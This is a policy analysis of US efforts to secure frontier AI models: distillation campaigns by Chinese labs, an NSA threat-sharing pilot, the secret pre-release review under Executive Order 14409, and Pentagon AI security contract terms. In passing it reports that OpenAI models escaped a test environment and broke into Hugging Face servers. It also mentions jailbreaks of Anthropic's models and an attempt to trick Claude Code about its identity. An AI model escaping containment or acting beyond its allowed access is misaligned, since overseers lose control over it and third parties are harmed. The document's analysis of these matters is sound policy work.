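Distillation is the only kind of model theft for which both a company and the government have published what they know. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

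Across all three, accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could send that many in a few weeks, so looking at accounts one at a time would miss most of the activity. Anthropic had to find features that many accounts shared, using internet addresses, payment patterns and metadata that pointed to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours.

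The table's middle column shows what Anthropic could learn about MiniMax from its own records, and the last column shows what an agency that intercepts foreign communications might add.

| Question | Anthropic's records | What the NSA might add |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the accounts? | Shared addresses, payment patterns, researchers' metadata | Who gave the orders, and whether Chinese officials knew |
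| What is MiniMax after? | The questions it asked, and the switch to a new model | How it used the answers in training |
| Which other companies is it copying? | No direct view | Its use of Google's and others' models |
| What will it do next? | Guesses from past behavior | Warning of new accounts or resellers, if the NSA overhears the planning |

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on September 8, reports that MiniMax used Claude and several of Google's Gemini models to improve its M2 model in late 2025. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product. The advisory names three more companies, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and puts the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

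It also describes how the Chinese companies buy access through "transfer stations," gray-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. They spread requests over pools of premium subscriptions, strip out identifying details, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Some of this information must have come from the American companies, and some may have come from intercepts. The agencies don't separate the two, so outsiders can't tell how much the NSA contributed.

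The advisory has weaknesses as evidence. It says DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so either the dates or the list of models must be wrong. The agencies also conclude that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction, which would be a much more serious charge. The central claim is better supported, because several companies reported the same thing independently. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access limits. Lawfare notes that Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini.

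The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' strategy, but they publish no comparison of the models with and without the copied data, so it is hard to tell how much the copying helped. The advisory discusses DeepSeek at the greatest length, although DeepSeek accounted for about one percent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. That count alone does not show how much DeepSeek gained, because a small number of well-chosen questions about reasoning may be worth more than millions of routine ones.

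The agencies recommend that companies watch for suspicious account activity, degrade the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information with one another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that include accounts running day and night, new subscriptions reaching their limits immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details. The company can then give a suspect shallower reasoning, or move the account to a weaker model without telling the user.

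That last measure depends on secrecy, because a distiller who notices it will move elsewhere. But the advisory warns that the Chinese companies test the quality of the output they receive to detect such countermeasures. SecureWorld also points out that a company that mistakes a legitimate heavy user for a distiller will be quietly selling that customer a worse product.

Sharing information looks most valuable, since each provider sees only its own part of a campaign, but it is also where the government has done least. In a memo of April 23, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. It also promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Four and a half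 months later, the advisory asked companies to set up the sharing but did not name anyone to run it. It also did not say what legal protection they would have, a serious omission because the 2015 information-sharing law covers distillation poorly.

### The Senate's proposed pilot

Section 701 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence authorization bill for 2027, would require the NSA director to start a three-year pilot program within 180 days of enactment. Through the AI Security Center, the NSA would share intelligence with AI companies about foreign efforts to exploit their systems. The bill defines threat information to include attempts to extract a model's abilities to build a foreign model, so distillation would count.

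The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the participants as "frontier" developers, but the bill uses different criteria. A participant must develop, deploy or operate AI models or "critical enabling infrastructure" and provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A cloud company that hosts models for the military could qualify, but a frontier developer with no such customer could not, even if a foreign intelligence service wanted its weights. A company that lost its government work would presumably lose its place. The bill also requires a participant to be a United States citizen, which is an odd condition for a company and one that Congress should clarify.

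The director could set further criteria for participants, such as relevance to national security, good existing security and staff with clearances. The director may not choose participants in a way that gives one a competitive advantage or a preference in procurement at another's expense, and may not exclude a company for its political or ideological views or those of its employees. The ban on favoring a company may be hard to follow, because advance warning of an attack is an advantage and large companies that already employ cleared staff are more likely to meet the criteria.

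The Center would have to write procedures for lowering the classification of what it shares. The bill suggests "tear lines," which divide a report into two parts. An analyst puts the full account, including how the NSA learned of the threat, above the line and a version that the agency can release more widely below it. In a case like MiniMax's, the upper part might describe an intercepted conversation between two managers, while the lower part might contain only the names of four resellers and an instruction to check accounts opened through them. Where the details matter, cleared employees could read a classified annex.

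Participants could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or mitigate malicious foreign activity, and could not share it outside the program or the intelligence agencies without the director's permission. That would complicate efforts to stop distillation, which often runs through resellers and small cloud companies that would not be members. The bill exempts information companies give the government from public records requests and preserves their trade secrets, but gives them no immunity from lawsuits, including antitrust suits.

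The pilot could not "establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development or deployment. This is probably meant to reassure companies that accepting a warning would not give the NSA a say in their engineering decisions. It also means analysts who know how a foreign intelligence service got into one company could not use the pilot to recommend a defense to the others. They would have to do that through other work, such as the section 6601 guidance.

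Section 704 would give the Center a more technical role, offering private and academic researchers a subsidized test-bed, a secure computing environment for AI security research. With a developer's consent, researchers could test its models before release. The NSA could restrict what they published only to protect classified or proprietary information, and would give developers voluntary security guidance based on the results. Companies rarely let outside researchers examine unreleased models on the researchers' own computers, and the test-bed could ease this lack of access, which has held back outside research.

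The section has two errors that need correcting before it becomes law. It directs the NSA to draw on resources from a Biden executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also amends the Center's statute without accounting for section 6601, which would leave two functions with the same number and put the rules for the guidance in the wrong place. Congress can fix both errors easily, but they suggest that somebody copied the text from an older draft.

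Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reported the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on May 20, 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar that day. The House writes its own intelligence bill, and the two chambers have to agree on one text. In recent years they have usually included that text in the annual defense act, which is how sections 6504 and 6601 became law. Negotiators were still working on this year's defense act in early December, so the pilot could become law, change or be dropped.

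### Does voluntary advice change what companies do?

How the NSA helps probably depends on whether the company would lose money from the theft. Distillation hurts a developer directly, because a cheap copy competes with the original. Anthropic investigated and exposed distillation campaigns before any agency published advice on how to stop them. Against distillation, a company needs information more than orders, and the NSA can supply some of that information.

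Identifying the attackers has not been enough to stop them. Anthropic named Moonshot as an attacker in February 2026. According to the September advisory, Moonshot then trained its Kimi-K3 on "significant" data taken from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the accusation. By mid-2026 Z.AI had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These cases came before the NSA's advice, so they are little evidence of how well it works, but they do suggest that detection has limited effect when each company works alone.

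Companies have less incentive to guard their weights against a top foreign service, as the Institute for Progress essay argued. For years the Defense Department required its contractors to protect sensitive information but largely took their word that they did. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not applying the required controls consistently, and the department later moved toward outside certification. Optional advice to AI companies about harder and more expensive measures is unlikely to work better than that largely unchecked requirement did.

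The NSA's advice could be better than most, because a warning that a particular intelligence service is inside a particular network gets more attention than a list of good practices. The Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, which The Cipher Brief's article cites as a model, shows what more active help might look like. Electric utilities share data from the edges of their networks, and government analysts compare it with intelligence that the utilities could not see. Participation is voluntary, but the utilities do not have to interpret a warning and work out what to do by themselves. NSPM-11 would allow something similar for AI companies.

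Companies also have a reason to be wary of the NSA in particular. The agency breaks into foreign computers, and it can use flaws in widely used chips or programs to do so. The government decides whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Section 710 of S. 4615 would require the NSA director to evaluate whether that process deals adequately with AI vulnerabilities and report to Congress. Until that question is answered, a company that opens its systems to NSA testers has to trust them to tell it everything they find.

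The NSA's advice can also become binding. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains that Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act requires security standards for the military's AI, which will become terms in procurement contracts. The NSA's guidance would be a natural source for those standards. Courts and insurers may also come to use the guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

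Neither section 6601 nor NSPM-11 requires anyone to check whether the companies follow the advice, so for now nobody outside the companies can say whether they do. The Senate's pilot includes an evaluation, due 90 days before the program ends. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and the NSA took the full 180 days to begin, the evaluation would reach the intelligence committees in about March 2030.

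## How does the NSA director decide which models the government reviews before release?

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides which models qualify for review based on how well they can hack. Officials give a model a classified set of tests, and if it scores above a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model." Its developer may then offer it for a voluntary 30-day review. But in June 2026, before the tests or the rules were due, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, and OpenAI held back a release at the government's request.

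### Mythos and the order of June 2

Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had shared only with selected organizations since April, prompted the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, Anthropic expanded that group from roughly 50 organizations to 200 the same day. Breaking Defense reported a figure of 150, which may be the number of organizations added.

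Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on June 11 that General Rudd, the NSA director, had told him the AI model Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA has not said what it found. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal test in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* also describes a controlled exercise. Shashank Joshi, whose article in the *Economist* spread the quotation, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. For instance, the testers may have started inside networks that an outside attacker would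 first have to reach.

Warner told the story while arguing for mandatory testing, nine days after Trump signed the order. His remark can't have prompted the order, though the White House may have heard the same thing from Rudd earlier.

The administration had argued for months about how far the review should go. An early, unsigned draft would have made it mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A May version would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump refused to sign it hours before the planned ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that version, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, Breaking Defense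 reported.

Whether Sacks is right depends on when the 30 days begin. Developers already spend weeks preparing a finished model for customers, and a review during that time adds little delay. If the review begins only when the model is ready to ship, it could delay the release by a month, and the leading companies release new models every few weeks or months.

### What section 3 requires

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 divides the work as follows. The National Cyber Director is the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy.

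| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and the voluntary framework | The Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (through the NSA director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (through CISA's director) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department |
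| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Nobody named |

The order gives the decision to the NSA director, not the Defense Secretary. The director has to consult the other officials but does not need their agreement. The Commerce Department, whose testing center CAISI was already evaluating models, has no part in the decision. Since the Secretary has authority over the NSA, Hegseth could presumably tell Rudd how to decide, but there is no public sign that he has.

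The wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. Officials must "determine the threshold" at which a model gets the label, and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Taken literally, this means that the director sets the threshold. Most commentators, and the NSA's public role since June, suggest that the director also decides whether a particular model has reached it. The difference matters in practice because a director who only sets the threshold can't make an exception for a favored company.

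The tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities," and officials have not described them. Such a test might give a model a program with a hidden flaw and count how often the model finds the flaw and writes a working attack. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The agencies share results with developers "as appropriate," so a company may never learn how its model scored.

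Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a hundred banks and software companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1. Under the framework, it could give the model to the government on September 1, because the government's 30-day head start ends when "other trusted partners" get the model. The order does not require the developer to wait another month before releasing the model to the public.

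The order does not specify what happens if the NSA finds something alarming on the last day of a review. It sets no standard that a model must meet before release and gives the government no power to extend the review. Officials could warn the company, ask it to wait, or look for another law that would let them stop the release.

The government must accept restrictions on how it protects, shares and uses the model, but the order leaves the terms to negotiation. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinize the terms before opting in, because they would be handing over a valuable product before it goes on sale. The restrictions on use matter because the NSA could use a model with powerful hacking abilities against foreign networks.

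Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the government gave up nothing by including this clause, because the courts would quickly have blocked a licensing requirement that no statute authorized.

### The August framework

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but the administration would not publish it, even though it was unclassified. The next day officials showed it to a group of companies at the White House. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present.

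Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk."

This definition seems to differ from the order's. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's hacking tests would not measure. The meaning of "state-of-the-art" also changes as models improve, while a test score can stay fixed. Several developers have released models with abilities similar to those of Mythos since April, so a fixed score set at that level would cover more models every month. A "state-of-the-art" standard would stop covering last year's dangerous models as soon as better ones appeared.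 Officials may have combined the two definitions, but outsiders cannot tell.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reported that it expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, it makes sense to leave these models alone after release and to examine them beforehand, when a warning could still do some good. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American program would be unlikely to reach those anyway.

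Officials from several offices would take part in the review, and the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to the models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a striking restriction on a company's use of its own product. The word may refer only to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders who might leak or steal a model on loan.

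Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. This makes the test more accurate, since a model's behavior can change a good deal in its last weeks of training. It also weakens Sacks's argument that the review need not cause delays, because companies have less preparation left to do during the review if the model is nearly finished.

The companies may not have the text of the plan. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that they had seen a draft and sent back edits, but that those briefed on the plan were essentially relying on memory. Lawyers would find it hard to advise a company to join the program without its written terms.

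### The withheld records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides agreed that month on which documents the government would look for, but the administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

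The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, dated October 30, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May 24. The government cites it as the record that covers the framework's legal authority, so the search apparently found no separate legal analysis of the finished program.
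- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The 28 messages are the best public evidence of how the system works. They show that officials were clearing a company's customers by name five weeks before the framework existed. The messages continue for nearly seven weeks after the framework's date, so the practice went on under the new rules. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted. If so, a company proposes partners from among its existing customers and the government approves them, which would give the large developers' customers an advantage over everyone else.

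The government claims that the framework is exempt from disclosure on national security grounds, but that exemption protects only properly classified records, and in August an official called the framework unclassified. Either the official was wrong, or someone classified all or part of it later. The government also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps the threat information that companies share out of public records. That law might cover some of the messages about partners, but it is an odd fit for rules that the government wrote. No court appears to have ruled on either claim.

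Even if Protect Democracy won its lawsuit outright, the most sensitive questions would remain open, because the group did not sue the NSA and said in its *Complaint* (2026) that it was not asking for the classified tests or the threshold.

### Which models has the government seen?

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants access to "all the models," which goes much further than the order's early look at the most dangerous ones. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that he did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system. Access could mean several things, such as using a model through the company's own service or running a copy on government computers. Running a copy would increase the risk of theft, because a foreign service would have another copy to steal.

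Forlini names two models that the government saw early, both before the framework was finished. OpenAI worked closely with officials before publicly releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. There seems to be no public account of a model going through the entire finished process, with a score, a determination by the NSA director and a 30-day review. The messages about trusted partners show that officials treated at least one model as covered, but the government's list does not identify it.

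Current and former officials told the *New York Times* that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This work was not a review under the order, but it gives the NSA an operational interest in the models that its director is supposed to judge.

### Is the review voluntary?

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with reduced hacking and biology abilities, to the public on June 9. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it could not provide either model to any foreign person, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all its customers.

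Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards that block dangerous requests. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* adds that officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. The institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, defends the decision as necessary for public safety.

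On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access for selected partners, citing progress on safeguards. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the models returned on July 1, after nineteen days.

Neither the NSA director nor section 3 had a formal role in the dispute. The Commerce Department used its export control powers, which section 3(c) does not change and which the department had never before used to control access to an AI model. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, as did Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the leading government bodies that test such models.

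OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day that Commerce began to relent. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default," according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the company to release the model, and OpenAI released it publicly the next day.

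Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that these events amount to licensing. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together create a license, though no single one does, because officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. On this view, OpenAI agreed to wait because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare, Conner kept the phrase "de facto" licensing and asked which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

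Several people well to Conner's right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order, and by June 26 described the prediction as correct. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's rules.

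The administration's defenders have some good points. Officials had a specific reason for acting against Anthropic, and they lifted the controls in stages as the company improved its safeguards. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI received a request, not an order. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed the voluntary approach.

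Courts offer companies limited protection, even if Just Security is right that they would strike down an unlawful license. A company that receives an informal request has no order to challenge, and one that receives a formal order may lose weeks of sales before a judge rules. The controls on Anthropic lasted nineteen days.

The program in section 3 is legally voluntary, but a leading developer that stays out knows that Commerce can pull its models from the market within hours. That can fairly be called licensing in effect, at least for June and July. The evidence since August is thinner. It is mainly messages about trusted partners, which show that the government approves early customers but not that it has blocked any release. The clearest test would be whether a company could decline the review, release a model as capable as Mythos and suffer no consequences, but none is known to have tried.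 Ropes & Gray expects the pressure to join to grow even without threats, because programs that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard for judging whether a company has taken enough care.

### Secret tests and secret rules

Critics of the secret threshold say that developers can't know in advance whether the order covers them. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, adds that outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role.

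Hickok also gives the main reason for classifying the tests, which is that an adversary could use them to work out which attacks the government can detect. The Next Web similarly argues for keeping the whole framework private because publishing it would let sophisticated adversaries learn what the reviewers check and what they miss.

This argument justifies secret tests much better than it justifies secret rules. The details that leaked in August concern who may submit a model, how the government stores it and who can use it. It is hard to see how a Chinese hacker would benefit from knowing these details. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and points to export rules as a way to do it. Under those rules, the government has for decades published simple thresholds, such as the length of an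 encryption key, so that companies could tell whether they had to apply, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can look up the length of a key but has to run tests to find out how well a model hacks. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or broad abilities, followed by the classified tests. Such a screen would sometimes catch harmless models, and companies might train models to stay just below a published line. But developers would know when to call the NSA, which they can't know now.

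More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

### A label that no one can refuse

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out on the day of the order that a company can decline to join the program but can't refuse the label. The NSA director applies the label using a test that the company can't see or contest.

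The label by itself creates no legal duty for the developer, and the order attaches no penalty to it. The NSA would also usually need the developer's help to test a model before release, so a company that refused would probably receive the label only after its product was on sale.

Koopman's worry is more serious if other officials start to use the label. The Commerce Department could treat it as a reason for export controls, and a cautious customer might avoid a model that the NSA had judged dangerous. A company might also welcome the label as proof that its product was among the best. The order provides no appeal in any of these cases. Even a short written explanation, with the classified details removed, would help a developer that believed the NSA had made a mistake.

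### The companies outside the room

Smaller developers complain that the largest companies helped to edit rules that no one else has seen. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer, because they don't know enough about the terms.

A developer with a less capable model has little to submit, and excluding it spares it the cost of a review. Nolan reports that some people think the exclusion helps companies trying to catch up. Others in the open-weight business fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved." Both effects are plausible, and there are no public data on which is larger.

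The choice of trusted partners has clearer consequences, because a bank that can use a powerful hacking model to find its own flaws a month early is safer than a competitor that can't. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the provision could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Conner imagines officials clearing one political party's national committee for a new model before an election and refusing the other's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but the government has withheld the names, so nobody outside could detect it.

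### Models that never leave the company

The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so the period never begins for a model that a company keeps for its own use. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole." It estimated that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of anything the public could use. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have never released a model, so the government does not see their work.

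This may be the most serious gap in protecting models from theft. A foreign intelligence service that stole an internal model would gain better hacking abilities than those the US government was using to defend itself, and the government might not know that the model existed. Internal models can also do harm without being stolen. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Protect Democracy, citing outside investigators, says in its complaint that about 700 AI agents took part. Axios found that the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly when they happen before a model's release.

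The order allows developers to ask whether models "under development" are covered, so the agencies could open the review to internal models without a new order. The institute proposes this as its simplest option. In August, however, officials advised developers to submit nearly finished versions, which runs counter to that proposal.

The institute's stronger option is for the president to *require* leading companies to hand over internal models as soon as they surpass each company's best existing model. That would be very hard to reconcile with section 3(c), and the president would need a statute authorizing it. The institute also suggests regular reports, perhaps monthly, on what a company's best internal models can do and how much computing power it uses to run them. These reports would give the NSA warning without creating another copy of the weights for a spy to steal, and companies could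 agree to them now.

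## What does the Defense Secretary require of companies that sell AI to the military?

A frontier developer can decline the review in Executive Order 14409 and ignore the NSA's advice, but it has to accept the Defense Department's terms if it wants to sell to the department. A contract can impose duties that no president could order a private company to take on. The contract can require the company to admit inspectors, screen its engineers or report a theft within days. Buying power is therefore the Secretary's strongest source of influence, but only over companies that want the business.

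Breaking the terms can cost a company more than the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while misrepresenting its compliance can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Justice Department reached settlements throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted security requirements in their contracts without spending the time and money to meet them.

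### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was left out because of a dispute over how the military could use its models.

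The eight companies do different work, so a single set of security terms is hard to write. OpenAI trains its own models, so it can promise to restrict employee access to the weights from the first day of training. Oracle mainly rents out computers, so it can promise only to protect what its customers store on them.

The amounts are modest for companies of this size. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, so even the full $200 million would have been under 2 percent of it. A developer may value other benefits of working with the department more, such as a reputation for being trustworthy with secrets and a foothold in a very large organization. GenAI.mil, the chatbot service the Pentagon introduced in December 2025, is meant for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors.

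### Security standards that become contract terms

Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act is the nearest thing in US law to a general security rule for AI developers. It requires the Secretary to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for the AI that the department acquires, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and tampering by adversaries. It must also include procedures for reporting incidents and monitoring systems continuously, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behavior and sells that expertise, so it has an interest in such rules succeeding.

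Protection has to be proportional to risk, so the Secretary could ask for something close to RAND's SL4 or SL5 for the few most capable models and much less for a program that sorts invoices.

The Secretary must then amend the department's procurement rules, "or take other similar action," so that the framework's practices bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. *CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, calls this an important first. CMMC is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's program for checking whether its suppliers protect sensitive information.

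The words "similar action" matter because most procurement rules do not automatically apply to some of the military's agreements with AI companies. OpenAI's 2025 award, for example, was an "other transaction," a flexible kind of agreement that Congress created to attract companies that avoid ordinary defense contracts. If the Secretary only amended the procurement rules, the new terms might not apply to some of the most important AI suppliers unless officials also negotiated them into each agreement.

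The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of the security requirements against the harm of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that the department will weigh them evenly. They cite Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo, which contains the phrase "speed wins" and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly. Kraus notes that the same strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that holds up AI. That would include a security requirement that delays a deployment by six weeks.

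Kraus also gives a reason for more optimism. Hegseth and Congress seem to agree on security, since Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. This is plausible, but they agree mostly in principle, and disagreements will probably appear when someone has to pay for a second data center.

The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that the department suspended the second phase of the certification program on July 13, 2026. This is a worse sign, because that phase would have made outside certification a common condition of defense contracts starting in November. Section 1513 directs the Secretary to build on this program, so the AI rules may end up relying on a system in which suppliers mostly vouch for themselves. The False Claims Act still applies to a supplier that vouches falsely, but the government usually finds out from a whistleblower,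 long after the contract is signed.

The section sets only one early date, June 16, 2026, for a progress report to Congress. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, still treated the framework as forthcoming. The government normally publishes changes to the procurement rules in the Federal Register for public comment, so companies should have some warning before the terms apply to them.

### The department's own AI systems

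Section 1512 covers the AI that the department itself runs. It gave the Secretary 180 days, also until June 16, to write and carry out a single cybersecurity policy for that AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The Congressional Research Service lists the risks the policy must deal with, including counterfeit parts, poisoned data, jailbreaks and unauthorized access. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

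This section places no direct requirements on suppliers, but it will affect them. If the policy requires the department to log every instruction a model receives, the department can only buy models that allow such logging. The Secretary also had to send Congress a review of current practices and gaps by August 31. The review was supposed to cover commercial products that monitor AI systems while they run, and whether the department needs more authority or money.

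Section 1532 bars the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, though the Secretary can make exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban protects the military from foreign models but does not stop foreign actors from obtaining American ones.

### Testing models before and after purchase

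Section 1533 requires a team from across the department, led by the head of the Pentagon's AI office, to write a common method for assessing AI models. The method must cover performance, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. It will apply to models already in use, and the team must also write guidelines for judging models that the department is thinking of buying.

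| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | The team is in place |
| January 1, 2027 | Leaders named for specialized areas |
| June 1, 2027 | The assessment method is finished |
| January 1, 2028 | The department has assessed all its major AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | The team closes |

The timetable is slow for this technology. By January 2028 the department will probably have replaced most of the models it bought in 2025 and 2026. A method that the team can quickly reuse on each new version would be worth the wait, but with a long one-time examination it would always be assessing models that are about to be replaced.

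Basumallik and colleagues are right that the definition of a "major" system is a bigger problem. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. An email assistant with 50,000 users would get a full assessment, while a planning tool that 40 officers use to choose targets might get none, although a mistake in it could kill people. Vincent reports research in which AI models acting as military decision-makers leaned toward rapid escalation and preemptive strikes when time was short. That kind of fault would matter most in a system with very few users.

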